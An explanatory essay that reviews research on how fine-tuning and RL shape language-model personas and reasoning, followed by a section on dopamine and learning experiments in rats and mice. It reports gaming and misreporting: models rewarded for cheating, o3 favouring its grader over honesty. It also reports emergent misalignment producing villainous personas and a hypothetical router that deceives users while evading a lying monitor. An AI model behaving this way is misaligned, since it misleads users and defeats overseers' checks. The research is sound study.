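Claude's preferences between tasks are the least settled case. The coin-flip test compared the base model with the finished one, so it shows that post-training mattered but can't separate the effects of SFT from those of RL. Testing a checkpoint from between SFT and RL would help, especially if the researchers also asked each model directly which task it would choose.

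The evidence favours RL as the source of orientation to graders. The trait grew during an RL run, and further RL that rewarded cheating strengthened it in two other models. In theory, varied RL should also favour this trait. Running the contrastive-belief test on Google's SFT-only and production models would show whether Gemini's RL had a similar effect that the original benchmarks missed. If the SFT-only models already sided strongly with the grader, the next step would be to repeat the test on models fine-tuned on answers from a teacher that had never been through RL.

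## Evidence from internal representations, and the persona explanation

Behaviour alone often can't show whether fine-tuning created a trait or made a rare one common, so researchers also examine the model's internal states. If a state that drives a trait in the finished model also exists in the base model, or appears whenever the model processes a certain kind of web text, then pretraining probably produced the state and fine-tuning changed how often it is active.

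### Features and steering

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns of change across the whole list. If activations move along one direction whenever the text turns sarcastic, that direction may be how the model represents sarcasm.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds such directions without a list of concepts to look for. It learns to rebuild each activation $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

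$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ belongs to one feature, $f_i(h)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. "Sparse" means almost all features are inactive at any token. One dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features and uses 64 at a time. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

Those passages show only what a feature goes along with. To test whether it affects behaviour, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

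$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Too large a value turns the output into nonsense, so researchers often use the strongest setting that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

### A villain inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used these tools to study why training on narrow bad examples can make a model broadly malicious. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They gave 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They steered the model with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

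The strongest of the ten features responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. It also responds to jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a character. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to ordinary GPT-4o made it answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one that is most active on long passages of satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors.

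Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a villain persona because that persona predicts the training examples well, and that the model then adopts the villain's other behaviour too. RL had a similar effect when they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. The model became misaligned in other areas, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". A reward carries far less information than a demonstration, so they infer that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. RL also misaligned a version of o3-mini without safety training more than the ordinary version, whereas safety training made little difference when they used SFT on GPT-4o. This fits the theory that RL depends more than SFT on what the starting model already does.

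The change also seems shallow. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had misaligned GPT-4o, 35 small training steps on secure code brought its misalignment back to almost zero on the same test.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Steering an otherwise well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B with a single feature raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%. This feature, too, responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored".

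The team chose about 30 promising features per model by reading their descriptions, and only a fifth of these caused misalignment. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect, so the descriptions were informative. But the rise in a feature's activity during fine-tuning did not predict whether steering with it would cause misalignment. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to reverse it consistently across subjects. A feature that can produce a behaviour is therefore not necessarily the means by which fine-tuning produced it.

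Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. One possible reason is that only the questions and answers show the assistant itself behaving like a villain. Another is that something about machine-written phrasing matters. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

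### Traits that the base model already represents

The toxic persona is one case of a wider pattern. According to Marks and colleagues, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found "persona vectors", which are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Steering along a persona vector brings out its trait. System prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning data can all move a model along the same vector, which suggests that fine-tuning changes character partly by the same means as a prompt. The "evil" vector breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining text about those subjects.

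Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for what distinguishes the assistant from other characters and found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the models' internal representations. The assistant sits near one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. Steering a model toward the other end seems to make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant, and some conversations, such as emotional ones, push it that way without steering. The base versions of these models have the same axis, where it appears to represent humans who resemble the assistant. So post-training, whether through SFT or RL, moved the default character along a direction that pretraining had already formed.

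Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of base and finished models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied seven base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions, using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's activations on about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a direction for that concern. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about care, for example, lay further along the care direction than other posts.

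All five directions worked in all seven base models, though the lowest scores were not far above chance. Next-token prediction was evidently enough to form them. Post-training then sharpened the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B and the sanctity direction in Mistral 7B, but blurred all five in Qwen2.5 7B.

Steering showed a larger difference. Yu and colleagues pushed each model along a moral direction and measured how its answers to a moral questionnaire changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a push of a given relative size had about 3.5 times as much effect after post-training as before, and in Mistral 7B about 20 times as much. In the Qwen models, post-training cut the effect to between a half and a quarter. The concepts came from pretraining, but post-training affected how strongly they influenced the answers. (Base models are often bad at questionnaires, as Liu and colleagues found with survey questions,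 so some of the increase may mean only that the tuned models understood the task.)

A model can also have a moral concept, such as care, without being disposed to act on it. It needs a concept of cruelty, for example, whether it is writing a convincing villain or refusing a cruel request. Finding moral directions in a base model therefore shows that the model can distinguish moral concerns, but does not show which of them it will act on.

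### How to reason and when

Reasoning habits are a better test of RL because developers have trained some reasoning models by RL alone and others by SFT alone. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* whether training teaches a model new techniques, such as checking a result or going back a step, or teaches it when to use techniques it already has.

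The researchers first trained an autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on sentences from a reasoning model's work, so that each feature stood for one kind of step. For each kind, they found a direction that makes the base model take that step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside. The base model is left alone unless the two models disagree on the next token. When they do, the reasoning model's activations indicate which kind of step comes next, and the matching direction steers the base model towards it. If the hybrid performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps and lacked only the ability to choose when to use each one.

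The clearest comparison uses three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives their accuracy on MATH500, in percent.

| How developers trained the reasoning model | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| SFT on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
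| SFT, then RL (QwQ-32B) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across several model sizes and three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the models trained by RL. For SFT, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches their detailed results only if QwQ-32B is included. When they replaced the learned directions with random ones in two of the RL pairs, the hybrid did worse than the base model. When they chose the kind of step at random, the hybrid closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model to coordinate moves it already has, while SFT on another model's solutions (distillation) teaches it new ones.

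On this account, RL leaves most of a model's abilities unchanged and trains the dispositions that govern their use. Reward therefore has a large role, even though the paper's title attributes the ability to reason to the base model.

Although the average was 76%, the hybrids were worse at matching the larger RL models. On MATH500 they closed 95% of the gap for the smallest model and 83% for the next, but only 50% and 60% for the two largest. In the larger models, RL added much that the hybrids couldn't reproduce. A commenter on Byrnes' post about imitation guessed that the finding was true of early RL-trained models but explains less as training grows.

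Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low scores for SFT could mean that their method failed to find the right directions. The SFT models copied R1, which was trained with RL, so some of the moves they learned may have first become common through reward.

Studies of circuits, the sets of components that a network uses for a task, also suggest that RL changes a model's internals less than SFT does. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Park and colleagues on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. SFT and distillation brought a group of new heads into use for reasoning, while RL with GRPO activated far fewer. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares SFT and RL as a model learns a new task. At first, both disturbed the base model's circuit only a little,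 and by about the same amount. Once the model had learned the task well, SFT had reorganised the circuit much more than RL had, even where SFT seemed to have changed the model's outputs less. The paper calls for tests on more models and tasks before anyone relies on this result.

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (July 2026) recorded one activation per sentence across each whole solution. They fitted a statistical model in which the network is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own rule for how the next activation follows from the last. Some states coincided with particular stages of reasoning.

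In all four pairs of models, the reasoning version moved between states in a more regular pattern than its base version. Despite the paper's title, persistence in a state rose clearly in only some pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next rose from 70% to 82%, which lengthened a typical stretch from about 3.3 sentences to 5.6. In Qwen2.5-14B, the chance hardly changed. When the team nudged base models towards the reasoning models' pattern of movement, the base models solved some hard problems that they had consistently failed before.

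This result is compatible with Venhoff and colleagues' result. A network can use familiar moves in a new order, and better timing might look from outside like more regular movement between states. But Harrasse and colleagues also suggest that RL may create persistence by rewarding whole solutions. Their experiment can't test this, because three of their four reasoning models were trained by SFT on R1's solutions, and the fourth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both SFT and RL.

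### What these tools are likely to miss

Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on the post-trained model too, which suggests that most features keep their meaning. They also warn of a streetlight effect, a bias toward finding what is easiest to see. Features formed in pretraining may be easier to interpret than those added in post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find reused features, whatever the true proportion.

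The tools also favor features that respond to pretraining text. An autoencoder learns directions that help it rebuild a model's activations on its training text, and Wang and colleagues used pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form in pretraining. Suppose RL created a new internal state that is active only when a model reasons about its grader. Web text would almost never activate that state, so the autoencoder would not learn a direction for it. The change would appear as reconstruction error or as small changes in dozens of old features. The finding that the important features also respond to pretraining text is therefore less surprising than it seems. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief, and that longer training may call for other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one set of directions from both versions of a model at once.

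Crosscoders do find some features specific to the finished model, though these made up under 1% of features in work by Minder and colleagues that Marks and colleagues cite. Such features often concern refusals, false information in a question, or questions about the model's emotions, which is where an assistant differs from ordinary text. Counting features therefore has the same weakness as counting bits, since a few features could account for much of what makes an assistant distinctive.

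### The persona selection model

The persona selection model offers a single explanation for much of this evidence. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to many earlier writers and describe their contribution as naming it and collecting the evidence.

According to the persona explanation, predicting text requires modeling the characters in it. For example, to continue a story in which David must decide whether to recommend a colleague for a job he also wants, a network has to model what David knows and wants. Marks and colleagues claim that pretraining therefore teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.

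They next claim that post-training refines how the network represents the personality, preferences and beliefs of one such character, the Assistant, by drawing on characters the network has already learned. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are evidence for this reuse, because post-training could instead have built the Assistant from nothing, with internal states unlike those for any other character.

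Finally, they claim that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. If so, it makes sense to predict the chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant wants or believes, even if the network running it has no wants or beliefs of its own. Readers can discuss Hamlet's motives in the same way, without attributing them to the paper the play is printed on.

These claims imply that training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This rule explains emergent misalignment. It also explains why a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states.

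Some behaviour of chatbots also seems to come from pretraining text, even after post-training. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They find it very implausible that post-training had rewarded an interest in paperclips.

The persona explanation is flexible enough to be hard to refute. Chatbots make mistakes that no human character would, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or calling 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then correct in the same reply. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to a network portraying the Assistant badly. That may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and alien behaviour counts as poor acting, few observations could count against it. The theory would also have fitted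 a different result in the emergent misalignment experiments. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could equally have explained a model that merely became careless. The training examples do look more deliberate than most careless code, though, and the bird-name result is harder to explain away. Correct predictions made before an experiment would support the theory more than explanations given afterwards.

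### Fine-tuning as conditioning

The strictest version of the theory treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in the sense used in probability. The network holds many hypotheses $h$ about who is writing, and each training example, with prompt $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, changes their weights by Bayes' rule:

$$p(h \mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; p(h)\,\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

The starting weights $p(h)$ come from pretraining. The finished model predicts text as before, but with the new weights. The earlier calculations about insecure code and cheese preferences both used this rule. Korbak and colleagues' formula gives RL a similar form, with reward in place of evidence.

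Taken literally, Bayes' rule makes wrong predictions. In the calculation about insecure code, each insecure program multiplied the odds of malice by 50, while a secure program would halve them. By that arithmetic, undoing 6,000 insecure examples would take about 34,000 secure ones, but Wang and colleagues needed fewer than 200. Bayes' rule also ignores the order of the evidence, whereas Tice and colleagues found that documents about AI affected a base model most when they came last in its training.

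At least one difference between gradient descent and Bayes' rule helps explain this. Bayesian odds would grow with every example, but under gradient descent the odds stop growing once the model predicts the training examples well, because those examples then hardly change it. Conditioning is still a good guide to the direction in which an example pushes a model, but a poor guide to how far the model will move or how long the change will last.

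Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is too strong. Their reasons include the features that appear only after post-training and the coin-flip test, in which Claude's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's replies.

### Operating systems, routers and shoggoths

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is, because even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network might have aims of its own. They describe a range of views, three of which matter most here.

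| View | Where goals come from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | only the characters that the network simulates | Understanding the Assistant is enough to predict the chatbot. |
| Router | the characters, plus a simple learned rule for switching between them | Behaviour looks human at every moment, but the switches serve a goal that no character has. |
| Shoggoth | the network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | In unusual situations the chatbot may stop resembling any character. |

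In the operating-system view, the network runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program, and has no goals of its own. On this view, post-training may add small extras, such as a filter against sexual content, but it doesn't give the network goals. In the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, the network is an alien mind and the Assistant is its friendly mask.

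Marks and colleagues illustrate the router with an invented case. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the chatbot misleads its users although neither character lies. A monitor that looked for internal signs of lying might detect the dishonest Alice but miss the switch. A router would probably be crude, so its hidden goal should be easy to guess from the training and might not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

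Existing observations don't distinguish well between these views. Finished models still write much like base models outside the chat format, which counts against the strong shoggoth view, since a network with its own aims should pursue them there too. The coin-flip result seems to count against the view that the network is a neutral operating system. But the Assistant's traits could carry over into everything else the network writes, which would reconcile the result with the operating system view, or the network itself could have taken on the Assistant's preferences, which would fit the shoggoth view.

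Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect characters to explain most behaviour. Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, and a network that can already simulate goal-directed people can easily use that ability to meet the demands of post-training. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, because a whale's flipper works very differently from a human arm despite sharing its bones. Heavy training could likewise reuse the machinery for simulating people and produce a model that no longer behaves like a person.

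They also point out that networks starting from random weights have become superhuman at chess and Go through RL alone. Enough reward training can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour even when a network has no characters to draw on.

### Whether more RL wears the character away

Byrnes predicts that the more of a model's ability comes from RL with automatic checks, the less human decency it will keep and the more ruthless it will become. In his view, imitation gives a model the range of behaviour found in people, faults included, while RL reinforces anything that raises the score. He contrasts recent models that pursue a goal without scruple with the Sydney chatbot, whose misbehaviour he considers very human and whose training he believes included no RL (others dispute that). He allows that methods such as inoculation prompting can reduce the damage, but argues that if a comparatively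 small amount of RL already causes obvious trouble, much more of it is a bad sign.

Under the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, with internal states that researchers can recognise from human examples. The dilution forecast instead implies that models will grow indifferent to anything the reward leaves out. The two can look alike in practice, because fiction contains many ruthless characters and RL could select a persona like theirs.

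Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, so any dilution should have had a chance to show. Marks and colleagues write that, intuitively, their theory has not seemed to predict less well over that year. This is an unmeasured impression from people who favour the theory, and they think it plausible that the theory could become much less useful as training grows. The forum post *How does reinforcement learning affect models* takes a middle position, arguing that weak RL may amount to choosing a character but that this description fails for strong RL. Its main evidence is that written reasoning can become less readable under heavy RL, which would not happen if RL only made a model more like some person. The post offers no data on how much RL it would take for the change to begin.

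Several experiments provide evidence about the forecast, but none is conclusive. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to betray the opponent. The model also became more selfish in a game about sharing money and on tests of social attitudes. Byrnes expects a change in this direction, but the persona rule also predicts it, since someone who betrays a cooperative partner is probably selfish elsewhere. OpenAI found that rewarding honesty and similar traits led to good behaviour more broadly, so RL doesn't always make a model worse.

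The forecast is mainly about RL that trains capabilities, and results for that kind of RL conflict. During o3's capabilities training, the model became more inclined to choose what its grader would reward, even when instructed to be honest. But in OpenAI's experiment with documents about AI, RL that rewarded only correct answers improved most of the scores for conduct in conversation.

*RL creates split personas* suggests how both could happen. When a coding environment rewards cheating, the model may learn that cheating is acceptable in general and in situations like that one in particular. Training in other environments cancels the general lesson, but part of the specific one survives. The model could end up with one character that behaves ethically in conversation and another that tries as hard as it can in complex coding tasks, regardless of the consequences. The post also predicts, with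 less confidence, that stronger training in good character will lead to more motivated reasoning, because a good character needs an excuse for doing what the reward favours. If this account is right, scores on conversational tests could keep improving while the dilution continued in coding tasks.

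## Animal experiments on dopamine and learning without reward

People who argue over RL and character treat learning from reward and learning to predict as different processes, as did the standard theory of dopamine. Experiments on rats and mice have challenged that theory. In the most direct ones, researchers switched dopamine neurons on or off for a second or two at a time while the animals learned which neutral sounds and lights followed one another.

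### The reward prediction error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it expected before. They took the formula from temporal-difference learning, a method in reinforcement learning:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

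Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V$ is the future reward expected from a situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Learning moves $V(\text{now})$ by a fraction of the error $\delta$.

Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and training has raised the tone's value to 0.8. The animal can't predict when the tone will sound, so the value just before it is about 0. When the tone sounds, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0, or 0.72. When the juice arrives, the animal expects nothing further, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.8, or 0.2. If learning adjusts the tone's value by a tenth of this error, the value rises to 0.82. If the juice had not come, the error would have been −0.8.

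On the first trial, the tone produced no error and the juice produced an error of 1, so the error moves from the juice to the tone during training. Dopamine neurons behave similarly. They fire at an unexpected reward, later fire at the cue that predicts it instead, and pause if the reward doesn't come.

In this theory, the tone acquires only a single number, which researchers call a cached value and which doesn't record whether the reward is juice or a food pellet. An animal might instead store a world model, a record of which specific events follow which. Experimenters can tell the two apart by devaluing the reward, for instance by making a rat ill after it eats the pellets. A rat with a world model should stop looking for pellets the next time it hears the tone, while a rat that relies on a cached value should keep looking until new experience with the tone lowers the number.

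### Sensory preconditioning and blocking

Animals also learn about events that have no value. In sensory preconditioning, researchers first present two neutral cues in sequence, such as a tone followed by a light, without reward. The animal's behaviour doesn't change. They then pair the light alone with food until the animal looks for food whenever the light comes on. Finally, they play the tone, which has never been paired with food. If the animal looks for food, it must have learned in the first phase that the light follows the tone.

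Blocking tests whether learning depends on surprise. In the usual version, an animal first learns that a noise predicts a shock. Researchers then present the noise together with a light, followed by the same shock. The animal learns little about the light, even though the shock follows it, because the noise already predicts the shock and there is no prediction error to learn from.

Melissa Sharpe, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues combined the two procedures in 2017. They first taught rats that cue A comes before cue X, then presented A together with a new cue, again followed by X. The rats learned little about the new cue, so prediction errors seem to govern learning even without reward. Because none of these events had any value, a dopamine burst should not have taught the rats which cue follows which if it only adjusted cached values.

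### Switching dopamine neurons on and off

The team used optogenetics to control the neurons. A virus gave dopamine neurons in the midbrain a light-sensitive protein, so blue light from an implanted fibre made them fire. Eighteen rats had this protein. Another 19 received a virus without it, so the light should not have affected their neurons.

On the first day, the rats had 16 trials in which they saw or heard A followed by X. On the second day, they had eight more of these trials and eight of each kind in the table.

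| Cues before X | When the light was on | Later search for food in response to the new cue |
|---|---|---|
| A with C | 2 seconds, as X began | more than for D, but only in rats with the protein |
| A with D | 2 to 3 minutes after X ended | little in either group |
| E with F | never | frequent in both groups (tested with F) |

The researchers then trained the rats for four days with X followed by two sucrose pellets, without activating the neurons. In the final test, the researchers presented C, D and F alone, four times each without food, and counted how often the rats put their heads into the food cup.

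In rats with the protein, activating dopamine neurons as X began restored the learning about C that A would otherwise have blocked. The same activation minutes later did not restore learning about D. The activation can't have caused this difference by directly rewarding visits to the food cup, because the rats hardly visited it while the laser was in use.

To find out what the rats expected when they encountered C, the team devalued the pellets for five rats by making them ill straight after they ate. Another five were also made ill, but about six hours apart from eating the pellets. The first five then searched less in response to C. This suggests that C had made the rats expect those particular pellets, through its link to X, and a cached value wouldn't produce such a specific expectation.

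The activation lasted longer than a natural burst, so it might have produced learning that dopamine doesn't normally produce. To address this, the team also silenced dopamine neurons. Seventeen rats had a protein that silences these neurons under green light, and 24 controls did not. All the rats had 12 pairings of A with X and 12 of B with Y, with the light on for two and a half seconds around the switch from B to Y. After both X and Y had been paired with food, the controls spent about as much time in the food cup during B as during A. The rats with silenced neurons spent less time there during B, although they had learned normally that Y was paired with food.

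### Whether the cue gains value

A critic could still argue that the dopamine burst also gave the cue some value. Visits to a food cup aren't a good measure of that, since a rat may go there because it expects food. Researchers instead test for conditioned reinforcement by taking away the food and letting the rat press a lever that only turns on a cue. Rats will press the lever for a cue that has come before food, even after the food has been devalued, so the test can detect cached value.

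In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) first tested whether rats would press a lever for cues after ordinary sensory preconditioning, without controlling any neurons. Twenty-two rats learned that cue A comes before B and C before D, and then that B comes before food. They pressed more for B than for D, but no more for A than for C. They did search for food more during A than during C, which shows that they had learned about A.

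Another 15 rats had the same training in the opposite order, with B paired with food first and A paired with B afterwards. These rats pressed for A about as much as for B. A cue that was never paired directly with food can therefore gain value, but apparently only if the cue it is paired with already has value at the time. This rules out one defense of the standard theory, that A gains value undetected while the rat is learning that B predicts food.

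In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) then tested cues that rats had learned about with the help of artificial dopamine bursts. They repeated the blocking experiment with eight rats per group and one-second activations. The activation again restored learning about C, but the rats pressed no more for C than for D. They did press for X, which had come before food.

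That experiment activated the neurons only a few times, and both theories predicted that the rats would search for food more. The team therefore designed the next experiment to use more activations and to test a case where the two theories predicted opposite results. Rats that have 12 pairings of A with B later search for food when they encounter A. After 48 pairings they no longer do, possibly because they have come to treat B after A as a different event from B alone, and only B alone came before food. If dopamine strengthens the association, adding it to 12 pairings should act like extra pairings and make the rats search less. If it adds value to A, they should search more.

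The 14 control rats searched for food more during A than during a control cue, but the 14 rats whose dopamine neurons were activated did not. That fits a stronger association, but the activation might instead have disrupted learning. A third experiment makes disruption less likely. In it, food followed A only if X came first, and followed B only if X did not. Activating dopamine neurons at the start of A or B, whenever X had come first, helped six rats learn these rules faster than six controls. After 280 such activations, the six rats pressed for X no more than the controls did.

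Together, these experiments are strong evidence that dopamine can strengthen associations without adding much value, but the statistics are a reason for caution. In the two optogenetic experiments of 2017 and the first two of 2020, the main test of whether the protein made a difference gave p-values of 0.049, 0.037, 0.041 and 0.038. All are just below the conventional limit of 0.05, and large effects would usually have produced some much smaller values. The four experiments also come from the same research group.

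Dopamine can also be rewarding in itself. Sharpe and colleagues found that rats would press a lever to activate the same neurons. They cite work in which a cue gained value after researchers paired it with dopamine activation many times, with no other event for the rat to learn about.

The firing rate may explain much of this apparent conflict. In 2024, Millard and colleagues reported that activating dopamine neurons at 20 pulses a second, which is close to a natural prediction error, supported lever pressing only if every press earned an activation, and didn't give value to cues. At 50 pulses a second, rats worked hard for the activation and treated it as a specific reward. The difference was due to the rate rather than the total number of pulses. The 2017 and 2020 learning experiments used 20 pulses a second, so their findings don't rule out that faster firing creates value.

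### Errors about sensory features

If dopamine helps animals learn about neutral events, the errors it signals must concern more than reward. In 2018, Matthew Gardner, Schoenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed that dopamine signals errors in predicting many sensory features, of which reward is only one. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains the mathematics behind this proposal, which uses an idea called the successor representation.

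For any current situation $s$ and possible future event $j$, the successor representation stores $M(s,j)$, the number of times $j$ is expected to occur, with later occurrences discounted. The error for event $j$ is

$$\delta_M(j) = \mathbb{1}[s' = j] + \gamma M(s',j) - M(s,j)$$

where $s'$ is the situation that comes next, and the first term is 1 if that situation is $j$ and 0 otherwise. The formula is the temporal-difference error again, with the occurrence of an event in place of reward. Learning adds a fraction of this error to $M(s,j)$. To get the value of a situation, the animal multiplies each expected event by its reward and adds up the results:

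$$V(s) = \sum_j M(s,j)\,R(j)$$

Suppose a light follows a tone for the first time. The error for the light is 1 + 0 − 0, or 1, even though there is no reward. If learning corrects 30% of the error, $M(\text{tone},\text{light})$ becomes 0.3, and the error on the next trial is 0.7. A version that adds up the predictions of all the cues present also produces blocking. If A already predicts X with a strength of 1, adding C leaves an error of 1 − 1, or 0, so the animal learns nothing about C unless an artificial dopamine burst supplies the missing error.

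The generalised account also covers observations that a purely value-based theory has trouble explaining. According to Carvalho and colleagues, dopamine neurons respond when a reward's identity changes but its size does not. If the neurons signalled only errors in value, this change should produce no error. In one set of recordings, researchers could work out the reward's identity from groups of dopamine neurons but not from single ones. That information faded as the animals got used to the new reward, as an error signal should.

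However, the successor representation by itself has trouble explaining the last step of sensory preconditioning. After the first phase, $M(C,X)$ might be 0.9, but $M(C,\text{food})$ is 0, and it stays 0 because the rat doesn't encounter C while learning that X leads to food. If only food has reward, the value of C remains 0.9 × 0 + 0 × 1, or 0, and the rat has no reason to search for food. The calculation works if X itself counts as rewarding. But in the 2017 experiment, making the rats ill from the pellets, with X absent, immediately reduced their response to C, which shouldn't happen if C gets its value from X's own reward.

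A world model avoids this problem because it stores the steps from C to X and from X to food separately, and can join them when needed. The successor representation can also avoid it if the animal replays old sequences, or if X reminds the animal of C during the food training, which links C directly to food.

Carvalho and colleagues describe experiments in which people learned two sequences of events, one ending in a large reward and the other in a small one. People then learned that either the rewards or the later steps had been swapped. They adapted to both changes, but better when the rewards were swapped, which suggests that they used a successor representation and a world model together. Errors in predicting sensory features could train either one, so evidence of such errors doesn't show which the brain uses.

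### Recording dopamine while rats learn about neutral cues

Optogenetic experiments show what dopamine neurons can do when researchers control them, but not what the neurons signal naturally. Learning might only require dopamine to be present, without dopamine carrying a prediction error.

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) measured dopamine release in two parts of the striatum, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum. Fourteen rats were given cue A followed by cue B 12 times, and cue C followed by cue D 12 times, without reward. At first, all four cues produced a burst of dopamine. The bursts shrank as the cues became familiar, but those for B and D, which the rats could now predict, shrank faster and further. When food came later, the same sites showed the usual reward prediction error,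 though more weakly in the dorsomedial striatum.

Familiarity alone should have affected all the cues equally. To test whether familiarity was the cause, Costa and colleagues reversed the order for another five rats, so that B came before A and D before C. The response to B and D returned on the first reversed trial, because nothing now predicted them.

For six more rats, the team kept the order but swapped the partners, so that A came before D and C before B. Dopamine rose after the swap. This is the most informative test because a change in expected value should hardly contribute to the rise. Even if rats find any new sound slightly rewarding, and A had therefore come to predict a little value, B and D were equally familiar and had never come before food, so replacing one with the other should hardly change that value. Dopamine rose over several seconds rather than within one, which Costa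 and colleagues suggest may be the time a rat needs to recognise that the sound is the wrong one.

The recordings therefore support the idea that dopamine signals prediction errors about specific neutral events, and not only that learning generally needs dopamine. But they are correlations, and the groups were small. Among the six control rats in the main experiment, those whose dopamine responses to B and D had shrunk most later showed the most learning about A, but six animals are too few to establish such a link.

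One result didn't fit. After B had come before food, the control rats searched for food more during A than during C, but their dopamine release was the same for both cues. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that animals use to infer outcomes, did reduce the dopamine response to A in the nucleus accumbens. Costa and colleagues suggest that the control rats' similar responses to A and C may reflect what the two cues had in common, or that dopamine release can differ from the firing of dopamine neurons.

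### Losing the taste for an absent reward

In *Devaluing memories of reward* (2025), Fry, Russell and colleagues used dopamine bursts to make mice like sugar less, whereas a burst that adds value should make something more attractive. The mice first learned that a sound comes before sugar water. The researchers then played the sound alone and made the mice ill. When the mice got sugar water again, they licked it as though it tasted worse, although they had never been ill after drinking it. The sound had evidently reminded them of the taste, and they had linked the illness to that memory.

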